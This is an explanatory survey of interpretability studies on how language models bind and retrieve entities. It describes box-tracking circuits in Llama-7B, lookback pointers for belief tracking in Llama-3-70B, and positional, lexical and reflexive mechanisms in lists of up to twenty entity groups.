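We can't determine what a head passes on just from where it attends. The position transmitters could be sending the label "F", the position of its clause, or the apple, if an earlier head had already copied it to the label. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers used a method from *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023).

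The method starts from triples of an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target answer. The target is what the model should output if one patches the right components from the alternate run into the original one. Each component $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes

$$w_i v + (1-w_i)v_a,$$

where $v$ is its activation in the current run and $v_a$ the one from the alternate prompt. Training adjusts the weights to make the target more likely, with a penalty for replacing many components. Afterwards each weight is rounded to 0 or 1, which gives a mask: a list of the components to replace. Patching one component at a time can miss heads that only have an effect together, whereas a mask can find them as a set.

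The components a mask selects depend on the choice of triples. Davies and colleagues looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that retrieve the value of a variable $x$ in short arithmetic problems. They first required only that an alternate prompt with a different $x$ change the answer to match. This selected ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, which probably write the finished result, because replacing them also changed the answer when the alternate prompt differed in its operation. When they added the requirement that a change of operation leave the answer alone, the mask selected nine attention heads and one MLP. On new problems, these components met the two requirements 84 and 82 percent of the time, respectively. The components copy the variable's value to the last token, but the experiment didn't test how they locate it.

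For Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues designed three kinds of triples, one for each thing that a head might carry. In a short version of their example, the original prompt puts the document in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The alternate prompt puts the book in Box A, the cup in Box B and the computer in Box C. Only its question varies:

| What the heads might carry | Alternate prompt asks about | Target after the replacement |
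|---|---|---|
| The object | Box B | cup |
| The box's label | Box Y, which is not in its list | pot |
| The object's position | Box C | cross |

The last row works like the "beer" outcome in the story of Bob and Carla. The alternate prompt doesn't mention a cross, and the cross isn't the answer to the original question. It is the expected answer only if the heads carry something like "third", which the rest of the model then applies to the original list.

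The researchers used 1,000 examples to train a separate mask for each kind of triple within each group of heads, then tested the selected heads on new examples. The object mask selected all 40 value fetchers. The position mask selected 5 of the 7 position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors, and these two groups also mainly carried position on the new examples. The structure readers had little effect in any of the three tests, so their name describes only where they attend.

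The position transmitters' output thus serves as a pointer at the querying position, and the value fetchers dereference it. The study doesn't identify the address at "apple" that the pointer matches. The researchers traced the information that goes into queries and values, but they found no heads that write such an address. The label can't be what makes the key match, because the model has not yet processed the label at that point. The apple's place in the list is an obvious candidate, and the lookback study tested for such an address a year later.

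### What "position" means

A position could be a token's number in the text, its distance from another token or its rank in a list. To find out which, Prakash and colleagues altered the alternate prompts, replaced the outputs of the position transmitters that carry position, and measured how often the model gave the object at the corresponding place in the original list:

| Change to the alternate prompt | Share of target answers |
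|---|---|
| Extra words between an object and its box | 0.38 |
| Filler text before the list | 0.35 |
| An extra box and object at the end | 0.31 |
| An extra box and object at the start | 0.25 |
| Three extra box labels before the correct clause | 0.20 |
| "Is not in" instead of "is in" for the correct box | 0.18 |
| The correct clause reversed, "Box C contains the disk" | 0.16 |

An extra box at the start, which shifts the rank of every box after it, did more harm than filler text, which shifts every token's position, or an extra box at the end, which changes no earlier rank. This suggests that the signal depends on a box's rank from the beginning of the list, much as Dai and colleagues later found for ordering IDs in Llama2-7B. But the last two changes don't change the rank and still brought the share close to the 0.14 expected from guessing. The researchers therefore suspect that the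 signal also depends on how the text relates the object to its box.

The best result in the table is 0.38. We shouldn't expect a figure near 1, because the model is right only about two thirds of the time and the patch leaves any other heads that carry position unchanged. Still, the patched heads alone don't usually determine which object the model picks.

The position signal in GPT-2 small also depends on wording. *Interpretability in the Wild* had suggested that it encodes the distance between the two mentions of John. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined it with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of recurring features. The features suggested that the signal is simpler and records whether the repeated name first came before or after "and" in "Mary and John".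 To check this, the researchers patched in activations from sentences with other names, filler at the start and filler between the two mentions. When the name stayed on the same side of "and", this preserved 93 percent of the gap between the scores for the two names, relative to removing the activations altogether. Replacing only "and" with "alongside" preserved 43 percent. That replacement would not have affected a signal that only counted names, such as "second name in the sentence".

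More recent models also seem to use position in this way. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model answering a multiple-choice question first finds the position of the correct option, then uses that position to look up the option's letter. They paired prompts that differed in both the letters and the correct position, so that swapping the position would produce a different answer from swapping the letter. On easy school science questions, masks over the dimensions of the residual stream swapped the position successfully 80 percent of the time in Gemma-2 2B's best layer and 82 percent in Llama-3.1 8B's. Distributed alignment search, which learns new directions in the vector instead of choosing among its existing dimensions, achieved 88 and 84 percent. These questions have only four options, and later work found that position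 alone predicts a model's answers poorly in long lists.

### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues then ran the 72-head circuit, without adjusting it, in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B was trained on users' conversations with a chatbot. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic, Goat-7B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and FLoat-7B without it. (Dai and colleagues describe FLoat-7B as fine-tuned on code, but Prakash and colleagues, who made it, give arithmetic.) They also searched for a circuit in Goat-7B from scratch and ran that in all four models:

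| Model | Accuracy of the full model | With only the Llama-7B circuit | With only the Goat-7B circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The original circuit recovers at least 88 percent of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. Goat-7B's own circuit has 175 heads in the same four groups, with the same connections between them. The researchers describe it as roughly a superset of the original, but it contains only 54 of the original 72 heads and lacks 13 of the 40 value fetchers. The masks showed the same division of labour as before, with position in groups B and C and the object in group A.

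Llama-7B scores 0.77 using only the heads in the Goat-7B circuit and 0.66 using all its heads. The base model's own weights can therefore already do much of what the arithmetic-tuned models do. The researchers suspect that some heads outside the circuit make the correct answer less likely.

To find out which step improved, they introduced cross-model activation patching. They gave Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model (Goat-7B or FLoat-7B) the same prompt, then replaced the output of one group of heads in Llama-7B with the output of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. Replacing the position transmitters' output raised Llama-7B's accuracy substantially, and replacing the value fetchers' output raised it to the level of the fine-tuned model. Replacing the output of the other two groups brought no improvement. These results show that fine-tuning left the format of the signals largely intact, so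 a position signal from Goat-7B still leads to the right object in Llama-7B.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning improved both the position signal and the representation of the object that the value fetchers retrieve. The evidence for the better position signal is more direct. The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their output in Goat-7B already reflects every earlier improvement, including the better position signal. Transplanting that output would restore full accuracy even if fetching itself had not changed. The transmitters' smaller gain suggests that something else improved too, but that could be the fetching, the object's own representation or the address at its token. Separating these possibilities would require transplanting the value fetchers' queries, keys and values one at a time.

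## Belief tracking in Llama-3-70B

The study of the seven boxes found a pointer at the end of the prompt but not the address it matched. In 2025, Prakash and colleagues looked for both in a model ten times as large. Their lookback study, the source of the Bob and Carla story, appeared in revised form at ICLR in 2026. It examines theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. Psychologists often test this ability with stories about a character who misses an event and therefore holds a false belief. The important difference from the boxes, for binding, is that each question now names both a person and a container, and the model has to match both.

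### The stories and the models

Most existing collections of theory-of-mind stories were still too hard for language models and lacked pairs of stories that differ in only one respect. In BigToM, an existing collection that the researchers also used, changing one event can make the rest of a story incoherent. For example, if opening a gate causes a flood, the flood no longer makes sense in a version where the gate stays closed.

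They therefore wrote their own dataset, CausalToM. It combines four templates with lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states. In the restaurant story, these are the people, the containers and the drinks. Each story has two people, who each fill one container. The prompt begins with instructions that people have a belief about a container only if they filled it or could watch someone else fill it, and that the model should otherwise answer "unknown".

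One template leaves out whether the two people can see each other. The researchers treat this as no visibility, so Bob has no belief about what is in Carla's cup. The other three templates add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." In this example, Bob knows the cup contains coffee, but Carla doesn't know what is in the bottle.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly without visibility and 99 percent with it. The researchers ran their main experiments on this model and repeated them on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories and excluded stories whose questions the model had answered incorrectly. With 80 pairs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 percent.

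### Two lookups for one drink

In the paper's terms, a lookback starts from a source reference, such as the ordering ID at "Carla" that marks her as the second person. Attention copies this reference to the recalled token, "coffee", where it serves as the address, and to the later lookback token, where it serves as the pointer. "Source" here means the token where the reference originates, "Carla", not the source position of the drink, which is "coffee".

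Prakash and colleagues contrast lookbacks with induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "Carla Ruiz" and later "Carla" again, an earlier head copies the first "Carla" onto the token "Ruiz", and the induction head at the second "Carla" attends to "Ruiz" because it carries that copy. The model copies the reference only to "Ruiz", because the second "Carla" already supplies the query. In a lookback, the model copies the reference both to the token that forms the query and to the token that holds the content, so the reference can originate at a different token from either. The researchers call this difference fundamental. The last step is much the same in both cases, though, since a query matches a copy that an earlier head stored alongside the content.

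For the story of Bob and Carla, they hypothesise that the model uses two lookbacks in a row. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

1. The model gives every person, container and drink an ordering ID, the kind of reference that Dai and colleagues had described a year earlier. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind. Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
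2. It copies the IDs of the person and the container to the token of the drink. "Coffee" now holds "second person" and "second container", beside its own ID, "second drink", and the word itself.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, the model gets their IDs from the earlier mentions and passes them to the final colon.
4. In the binding lookback, the colon's "second person, second container" matches the same pair at "coffee". The payload that comes back is the ID "second drink", and not yet the word "coffee".
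5. In the answer lookback, "second drink" serves as a new pointer. It matches the ID at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word.

The payload of one lookback is thus the pointer of the next. A programmer in the language C would call this a double pointer. If $c_i$, $o_i$ and $s_i$ are the ordering IDs of the $i$-th person, container and drink, and $q_c$ and $q_o$ are the IDs of the person and container in the question, the algorithm is

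$$(q_c, q_o) = (c_i, o_i)\;\Rightarrow\; \text{fetch } s_i \;\Rightarrow\; \text{fetch the drink stored at } s_i.$$

The account assumes two lookups because, in experiments, the colon behaves for many layers as if it holds the ID without the word "coffee". Otherwise, one lookup would seem to be enough, since the word is already stored beside the address that the binding lookback matches.

The pseudocode for the algorithm has no branch for questions whose answer is "unknown". If someone asks what Bob believes about the cup, the pointer is "first person, second container", which matches neither drink's address. In an ordinary attention head, each address would match half of the pointer, so the model must have some way to distinguish a half match from a full one.

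### Patching people, drinks and the final colon

The researchers first traced where information travels, without testing what it represents. They asked the same question about a person in two versions of a story. The first version leaves that person out, so the model answers "unknown", and the second includes them. The researchers then copied activations from the second version into the first, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded which copies changed the answer to a drink. They used similar pairs to trace containers and drinks. Information about the person and the container moved from their earlier mentions to the final token. In later layers, information about the drink moved directly from the drink's token to the final token, where it replaced the information about the person and the container.

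This tracing also counts against the possibility that the pointer leads to a copy of the drink at a nearby full stop. A patch at "beer" in a late layer can't change what the full stop received in earlier layers, so if the model read the drink from that copy, late patches at "beer" would have no effect.

The tests of the algorithm all start from the story in which the model answers "coffee" when asked about Carla and her cup. The other story has Carla and the cup in the first sentence and Bob and the bottle in the second.

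| Activations replaced | Drinks in the other story | Predicted answer | Layers where the model gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and containers, with the drinks' tokens frozen | New | beer | 20 to 34 |
| Drinks | The same | beer | 33 to 38 |
| Final colon, if it holds the pointer | New | beer | 34 to 52 |
| Final colon, if it holds the answer | New, including tea | tea | After 56 |

The researchers freeze the drinks' tokens because the model copies each source reference twice. In the other story, Carla and the cup come first, so their activations carry the IDs "first person" and "first container". When the researchers put these activations into the original story, the question about Carla produces the pointer "first person, first container". If the model recomputes the rest, it also copies the new IDs to "coffee". The pointer and the address have then changed in the same way, so they still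 match and the answer remains "coffee". With the drinks' tokens frozen, "coffee" keeps its old address, and only the address at "beer" matches the new pointer.

When Prakash and colleagues ran the intervention with the freeze, the answer changed to "beer". The intervention had little success without the freeze. That failure alone could mean that the ordering IDs don't matter, and the success alone could be a side effect of the patch. Together, the two results are hard to explain unless the model makes two copies of the same reference.

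The researchers also changed each half of the pointer separately, using questions whose answer is "unknown", like the one about Bob and the cup. When they swapped only the people's IDs and kept the addresses fixed, Bob's half of the pointer became "second person". The pointer now matched a whole address, so the model named a drink, attributing to Bob a belief about a cup he never saw anyone fill. A similar test on the containers' IDs also changed the answer from "unknown" to a drink. So did changing the ID at the word for the person or the container in the question. The model therefore assembles the pointer at those words first and then moves it to the colon.

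Patching the activations at the drinks tests for the address that the box study hadn't identified. Both stories contain beer and coffee. The researchers replaced the activations at "beer" with those at "beer" in the other story, and did the same for "coffee". This keeps the words but changes all their ordering IDs, so "beer" now carries "second person", "second container" and "second drink". The question about Carla still produces the pointer "second person, second container", which now leads to "beer". The patch didn't have this predicted effect in early layers, as one would expect if the activations there hold the words but not yet the IDs.

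It's less clear why the effect is confined to such a narrow range. The patch also moves the drinks' own IDs, which the answer lookback is supposed to need as addresses until some point after layer 52. At layer 45, for example, the colon already holds "second drink" and the patch moves that ID to "beer", so the model should still answer "beer". But the agreement with the prediction was strongest only up to layer 38. Perhaps the pointer for the answer lookback also depends on something that the hypothesis leaves out and the patch doesn't move, such as the position of the drink's token in the text.

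### The drink that neither run would have named

The patch at the final colon is the strongest evidence against copying forward. With the patch applied in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer" almost 100 percent of the time, although neither run gives that answer without it. The story has only two drinks, so a model damaged by the patch might sometimes answer "beer" too, but it would not do so almost every time.

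The researchers then narrowed the patch from the whole residual stream vector to a few directions within it. They adapted the learned masks from the box study to select directions instead of attention heads. They used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in activations from 500 examples, then trained a mask on 80 pairs of stories to keep as few of these directions as possible. Of the vector's 8,192 dimensions, the pointer needed 20 and the answer needed 33.

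This strengthens the case for a reference, because patching only 20 dimensions leaves the rest of the colon's vector unchanged from the original run. If the rest contained a usable copy of "coffee", that copy should have kept the answer at "coffee", or at least made that answer more likely. A copy too faint to influence the output could still exist.

The steps also occur in a consistent order across layers. The drinks' tokens have their addresses by layer 33, the reference to the right drink reaches the colon by layer 34, and the drink itself arrives there between layers 52 and 56. For about 18 layers, the colon holds a reference to the drink but not the drink itself. It isn't known why the model doesn't use the reference sooner.

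None of these patches acts on queries and keys directly. They replace residual streams, and the claim that attention matches the pointer with the address is the most natural explanation of the results. To connect the two, Prakash and colleagues looked at the weights of the attention heads. For each head $i$, they computed

$$\lVert \tilde{Q}^{(i)} S \rVert_F,$$

where $\tilde{Q}^{(i)}$ is the head's part of the query matrix, normalised, and $S$ contains the directions that hold the pointer. A high value means that the head reads strongly from those directions when it forms its query. The highest values were in later layers, and heads in later layers also read the most from the answer's directions when forming their values. This is what one would expect if these heads perform the answer lookback, but it is a correlation in the weights. In the box study, path patching had tested the effect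 on the queries themselves. On the project page of Prakash and colleagues, they describe a part of that older circuit as similar to the answer lookback, so the two studies support each other here.

### Why a model would wait for the question

Prakash and colleagues argue that a model can't predict which question will follow a story. A CausalToM story has two people and two containers, and a question can pair either person with either container, so there are four possible questions. With $n$ people and $n$ containers, there would be $n^2$ questions but only $n$ drinks that need an address, so working out every answer in advance quickly becomes wasteful as $n$ grows.

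However, this counts against precomputing answers more than against copying forward. A model could carry all the drinks to later tokens without deciding which question each one answers, and that would require $n$ copies, not $n^2$. The objection to copying therefore has to be about space, but space can't be the problem in these stories, because two copies of a drink would take up less than 1 percent of the vector if each takes up 33 dimensions. The argument is stronger for the long documents in training data, which contain far more facts than a model could carry along. A model that learned lookbacks on such documents may use them on short stories too. The researchers offer the explanation as an intuition about training, but they haven't tested it, since they studied only trained models.

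### When one person can watch the other

When one character can observe another, the model needs an extra step before the binding lookback can succeed. Suppose that Bob can observe Carla and the question is what he believes her cup contains. The right answer is now "coffee", but Bob's pointer, "first person, second container", doesn't match the address at "coffee", so the model first has to connect Bob to Carla.

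Prakash and colleagues propose that the model does so with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. In the sentence about who can observe whom, the model forms a visibility ID. One copy stays in that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question and answer tokens as a pointer. Dereferencing the pointer brings information about the person Bob can observe to these tokens.

To test this, the researchers used an original story in which the first person can't observe the second, so that the answer is "unknown", and another in which the first person can. A successful patch changes "unknown" to the drink. They patched three sets of tokens:

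| Tokens replaced | Layers where the answer changed to the drink |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentence | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | From about 10 onwards |

From layer 24 to layer 31, neither patch works alone. The researchers think the model has made its two copies by then but hasn't yet brought the payload across. Patching only the visibility sentence changes the address but leaves the old pointer in the question, while patching only the question changes the pointer but leaves the old address. Either way the address and pointer don't match, and only patching both places makes them match again.

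This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the other two lookbacks. Patching both ends replaces everything from the visibility sentence to the end of the prompt, so it should work under almost any account of how the model gets the answer. The gap in the middle layers is more informative, because a single quick copy from the sentence to the question wouldn't leave one. But gradual copying might leave a gap if several heads in different layers each move part of the information, since halfway through neither end would hold enough of it to change the answer. This experiment has no equivalent of the patch that yields "beer", for which a lookback and a copy predict different words.

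The researchers couldn't determine what the payload contains, but they speculate that it is the ordering ID of the observed person. In the example, this would supply "second person" for Bob's question about the cup, and the binding lookback could then find the coffee. They looked for support with attention knockout, blocking the second visibility sentence from attending to the first visibility sentence, to the story sentence about the observed person, or to both, and then restoring the connections one layer at a time. Every version reduced accuracy. They attribute the losses up to layer 15 to missing ordering IDs, which the model has to retrieve for the names in the second visibility sentence. The losses continued after that, especially when they blocked both sentences. The model must therefore retrieve other information there too, but the knockout doesn't identify it.

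Later work uses this lookback without retesting it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, distinguish beliefs that a text states, such as that Anna believes the cup is blue, from beliefs that a model must infer from what Anna saw. In 7-billion-parameter models, they trained a small subspace at the answer token to control the colour in the answer. Changing whom the character could see reversed the inferred belief in 99 percent of cases and hardly affected the stated one. Yet in models without instruction tuning, a subspace trained on one kind of belief controlled the other at 74 to 97 percent of its usual strength. They conclude that both kinds end up in the same place, and that only the inferred kind needs the lookback that Prakash and colleagues described. However, their patches don't trace how the value gets there, and a colour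 at the answer token could also have been copied there.

The same subspace changed answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about belief. Another subspace, at the querying position, selects whether the model answers with the character's belief or with the fact. Steele and colleagues call this second subspace a router. They think it may be close to the pointer of a lookback, but say that only a test on queries and keys could establish this.

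Their result also affects how to interpret CausalToM. When neither person can see the other, a model can answer every question by checking whether the named person filled the named container, without representing belief as different from fact. The binding and answer lookbacks are therefore good evidence about how a model retrieves bound facts, but much weaker evidence about theory of mind.

### Other models, other stories and a third person

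The same patches gave the same overall pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, including the change to the drink that neither run would have produced without patching. Because of limited computing power, Prakash and colleagues patched only whole residual streams in these models, so it's not known whether the models' pointers also fit into a few dimensions. Although Qwen is the smallest model tested, its result is important because it comes from a different model family, while the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter Llamas are closely related.

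BigToM is a test of whether the mechanism depends on the fixed wording of CausalToM. Its stories are more varied, and not every experiment was possible with them. For the final colon, the researchers paired unrelated stories. In one pair, the original story mentions oat milk before almond milk, and the right answer is the almond milk. In the other story, the right answer is the state mentioned first, a thrilling plot. If the last token holds a reference such as "first", the patched model should answer with oat milk, and it did. The layers in Llama-3-70B-Instruct were close to those for CausalToM:

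| Patch | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, pointer | 34 to 52 | 33 to 51 |
| Last token, answer | After 56 | After 59 |
| Visibility sentence only | 10 to 23 | Up to 17 |
| Later tokens only | After 31 | After 26 |

However, the directions that hold the pointer differed considerably between the two datasets, even though the pointer seems to mean the same thing in both. The researchers don't explain why. This seems hard to reconcile with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that binding IDs from one task can replace those in another, but the models and tasks differ, so there may be no contradiction. Still, a mask trained on restaurant stories probably wouldn't find the pointers in other kinds of text, and failing to find them wouldn't show that the model has none.

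The experiments also left out stories that the model got wrong, so they show how it retrieves a drink when it succeeds, but not whether it fails by forming a bad pointer, attending to the wrong address or in some other way. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) gives a hint from nested questions, such as what Anna thinks that Ben thinks. When Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answered correctly, blocking attention to the paragraph with the relevant event lowered the log-probability of the answer by 12 to 17 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Blocking the paragraphs that matter for shorter versions of the question had much less effect.

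Many wrong answers would have been correct for a shorter version of the question with fewer levels of belief. For these answers the pattern reversed, and blocking the paragraph for the shorter question had the largest effect in 81 percent of cases for Gemma and 90 percent for Qwen3. The models seem to have correctly retrieved a fact from the wrong place, as a lookback with a bad pointer would. But blocking a whole paragraph removes both the facts and any references to them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models used a lookback or copying.

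The main experiments also involve only two people, two containers and two drinks. With two items, the experiments can't distinguish "second" from "last" or "not the first", and a patch that makes the model switch drinks has only one other drink in the story to switch to. Prakash and colleagues therefore added a third person, container and drink. All three models could still solve the version without visibility, but none reliably solved the version with visibility. The researchers repeated the patches for the binding and answer lookbacks on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same mechanism.

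## Retrieval among twenty entity groups

The lookback experiments use only two or three people, so they can't show how a model retrieves facts from a long list. Suppose a model's ordering IDs are precise at both ends of a list but blurred in the middle. With two people, each is at an end, so order alone would seem to explain every answer. Adding a third puts only one person in the middle, and the model could confuse her with only two others.

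Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, give an example of a hypothesis that holds only for some inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C" and found a place in the network that seemed to hold the answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs, the hypothesis worked well mainly where A and B were not both true. On those inputs, the answer equals C, so a part of the network that tracks only C looks as if it holds the whole answer. Short lists could favour the ordering hypothesis in the same way.

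In October 2025, *Mixing Mechanisms* extended the tests to lists of up to twenty entity groups, where a group is the items stated together in one clause. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger studied nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten tasks, one with groups of two items (an object and a box) and nine with groups of three, such as a person, a kind of music and an instrument. They tested all nine models on the box and music tasks, and gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it on all ten.

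The researchers criticised the earlier evidence for retrieval by order. The studies that explained a model's behaviour well used only two or three groups. Those with seven groups, including the one on Llama-7B, found signs of an order signal, but with low causal faithfulness, meaning the model often didn't give the predicted answer after an intervention.

### Three kinds of pointer

Gur-Arieh and his colleagues compared three mechanisms that differ in what the last token of the prompt holds just before the model retrieves the answer. For example, the prompt might be a story whose fourth and final clause is "Tim loves tea", followed by the question "What does Tim love?"

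- In the positional mechanism, the last token holds the group's place in the list, "fourth", and the model fetches the food from the fourth group. Ordering IDs work like this.
- In the lexical mechanism, the last token holds the entity named in the question, "Tim", and the model fetches the food from whichever group contains Tim.
- In the reflexive mechanism, the last token holds a direct pointer to the answer entity, "tea". The pointer originates at "tea" and leads back to it.

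All three mechanisms are lookbacks, because the model returns to the word "tea" for the answer. The address there has to be "fourth" for the positional mechanism, a copy of "Tim" for the lexical one, and something derived from "tea" itself for the reflexive one.

When a model answers normally, all three lead to the same food. To separate them, the researchers used pairs of stories like this one:

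| | Original story | Other story |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second clause | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third clause | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth clause | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They saved the residual stream at the last token of the other story and wrote it over that of the original story at its last token. In the other story, Ann is in the second clause and loves pie. If the saved vector holds "second", the model should answer "jam", the second food in the original story. If it holds "Ann", the model should answer "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original. If it holds a pointer to pie, the model should answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

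In this test, unlike the one with Bob and Carla, each outcome has its own word. The researchers let the group that each mechanism predicts vary freely over the list of twenty, so a model that picked a food at random would match any one mechanism only 5 percent of the time.

### When the answer comes first

The reflexive mechanism seems roundabout, since a model can only point to the answer after it has worked out which entity that is. It makes sense because attention can only look back to earlier tokens. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" The answer, Tim, comes before tea in the clause, so the residual stream at "Tim" can't contain a copy of "tea". A lexical pointer to tea would therefore find no matching address at "Tim". The researchers propose that the model takes another route:

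1. The token "Tim" provides a reference to itself, and attention copies this reference forward to "tea" in the story.
2. The question names tea. Its token attends to the earlier "tea" and collects the reference.
3. The reference moves on to the last token of the prompt, where it serves as the pointer.
4. An attention head at the last token follows the pointer back to "Tim" and fetches the name.

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) concludes that even if a probe fails to decode a later value at an entity's token, the token can still hold an address for that value and so play a role in retrieval.

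Under the proposed route, the question's token must attend to the story to get a reflexive pointer but not a lexical one, because the lexical pointer is just the word in the question. Attention knockouts in the box task support this. When the answer came first in its clause, the researchers blocked the question's token in layers 8 to 12 from attending to the same word in the story and to the token after it. Accuracy fell to 6 percent. When the answer came last, they blocked the question's token from attending to any of the story's entities in any layer, and accuracy was still 90 percent. This removed the token's direct access to the group's place in the list, so the model could apparently answer without that information, unless the last token collected it separately.

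Other knockouts confirmed that the last token gets its information from the question's token. Blocking this connection in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98 to 37 percent. Some of the information went through the next token instead, and blocking that route too reduced accuracy to 8 percent or below.

The researchers also looked for the addresses at the entities' own tokens. To test for a positional address, they paired "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q" with a version that states the same facts in reverse order. They then replaced the activations at "A" with those at "A" from the reversed version, and did the same for "Q", which keeps each letter but changes its place in the order. A model that relies on positional addresses should now answer "A" when asked where the ball is. In gemma-2-2b-it, this patch and a similar one for lexical addresses worked in layers 12 to 19,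 while the patch for reflexive addresses worked in layers 6 to 12. The model needs a reflexive address sooner because it must first fetch the address from the story and then use it to fetch the answer.

### A pointer to cod

The reflexive mechanism is closer to copying forward than the other two are. Information specific to Tim moves to a later token before the question arrives, and the last token receives it before retrieval. The patch in the example can't show whether that information is a pointer or the answer itself, because the original story contains pie and either one would produce "pie".

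The researchers therefore changed the other story so that Ann loves cod, a food that doesn't occur in the original story. If the last token already holds the answer, the patched model should output "cod". If it holds only a pointer to cod, the pointer has no match in the original story, and the model should output something else.

This test used gemma-2-2b-it and questions whose answer comes first in its clause. Patching the last layer before retrieval didn't make the model give the new word, but patching one layer later did. The second result shows that the model doesn't simply avoid words that are missing from its story.

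A knockout experiment supported the same conclusion for answers that appear in the original story. When the researchers patched in the pointer and blocked the last token from attending to the entity the pointer referred to, the model no longer gave that entity as its answer. One layer later, the block made no difference because the model had already retrieved the word.

So even with a reflexive pointer, the model fetches the answer from its source position. But this pointer contains more information about the answer than an ordering ID does. "Second" could lead to any food, whereas a pointer that leads only to cod must contain something specific to cod, and a probe might well decode the word from it. Therefore, even when a probe finds an attribute at a later token, the model may still have to fetch it from the source before outputting the word.

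### Order blurs in the middle of the list

The researchers used these tests to measure how much each mechanism contributes at each position in a list of twenty groups. When the patched signal pointed to the first or last group, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers.

The order signal is still present in the middle groups, but it is blurred. Many of the answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms came from groups close to the predicted one, and they became rarer with distance. If the signal points to the tenth group, for example, the model might give the item from the ninth or eleventh. Linear probes showed a similar pattern. They could easily tell the first and last groups apart from the others, but the activations of middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups.

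Adding groups also lengthens the text, so the researchers separated the two effects by padding lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler to the length of a twenty-group list. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups seems to cause most of the blur. This explains how the earlier studies could be right about short lists even though order alone fails in long ones.

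The answer's position in its clause determines which of the other mechanisms takes over. When the answer is the first of three items, the model relies on the reflexive mechanism. When it is last, the model relies mainly on the lexical one, and when it is in the middle, the model uses both. One-way attention would produce this pattern, because a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. In "Mary performed pop music on the guitar", the token "guitar" can hold copies of both "Mary" and "pop" as addresses, "pop" can hold only a copy of "Mary", and "Mary" can't hold a copy of either later item.

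The signals also affect each other. When the lexical pointer led to a group near the one indicated by the positional signal, the lexical effect became stronger and the positional one weaker. When the lexical and reflexive pointers led to nearby groups, the reflexive one suppressed the lexical one. In ordinary text, the signals agree. When the researchers made the positional signal point to the same group as the reflexive or the lexical one, the model consistently gave that group's entity. A blurred positional signal can therefore narrow the search to one part of the list while a sharper signal picks out the group.

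### Adding up the three signals

To check whether the three mechanisms are enough to explain the model's behaviour, the researchers wrote a formula that predicts how likely the model is to answer with each group's entity after a patch. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The score of group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\},$$

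and a softmax over the groups turns the scores into probabilities.

The first term is a bell curve centred on the group that the positional signal indicates. In the other two terms, $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so each pointer raises the score of only one group. The weights $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ can differ for each place in the list. The width of the bell curve also depends on the place:

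$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma,$$

where $n$ is the number of groups. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the curve gives a neighbouring group only about 14 percent of the score at the centre. If $\sigma$ is 3, the neighbour gets about 95 percent, and the positional term can hardly distinguish the two.

The researchers fitted the formula to gemma-2-2b-it on the music task. For each of the $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, they averaged the model's probabilities over 150 patches. They used 70 percent of the combinations for fitting and split the rest between validation and testing. The formula has only 44 adjustable numbers for a list of twenty, too few to fit each combination separately. The fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

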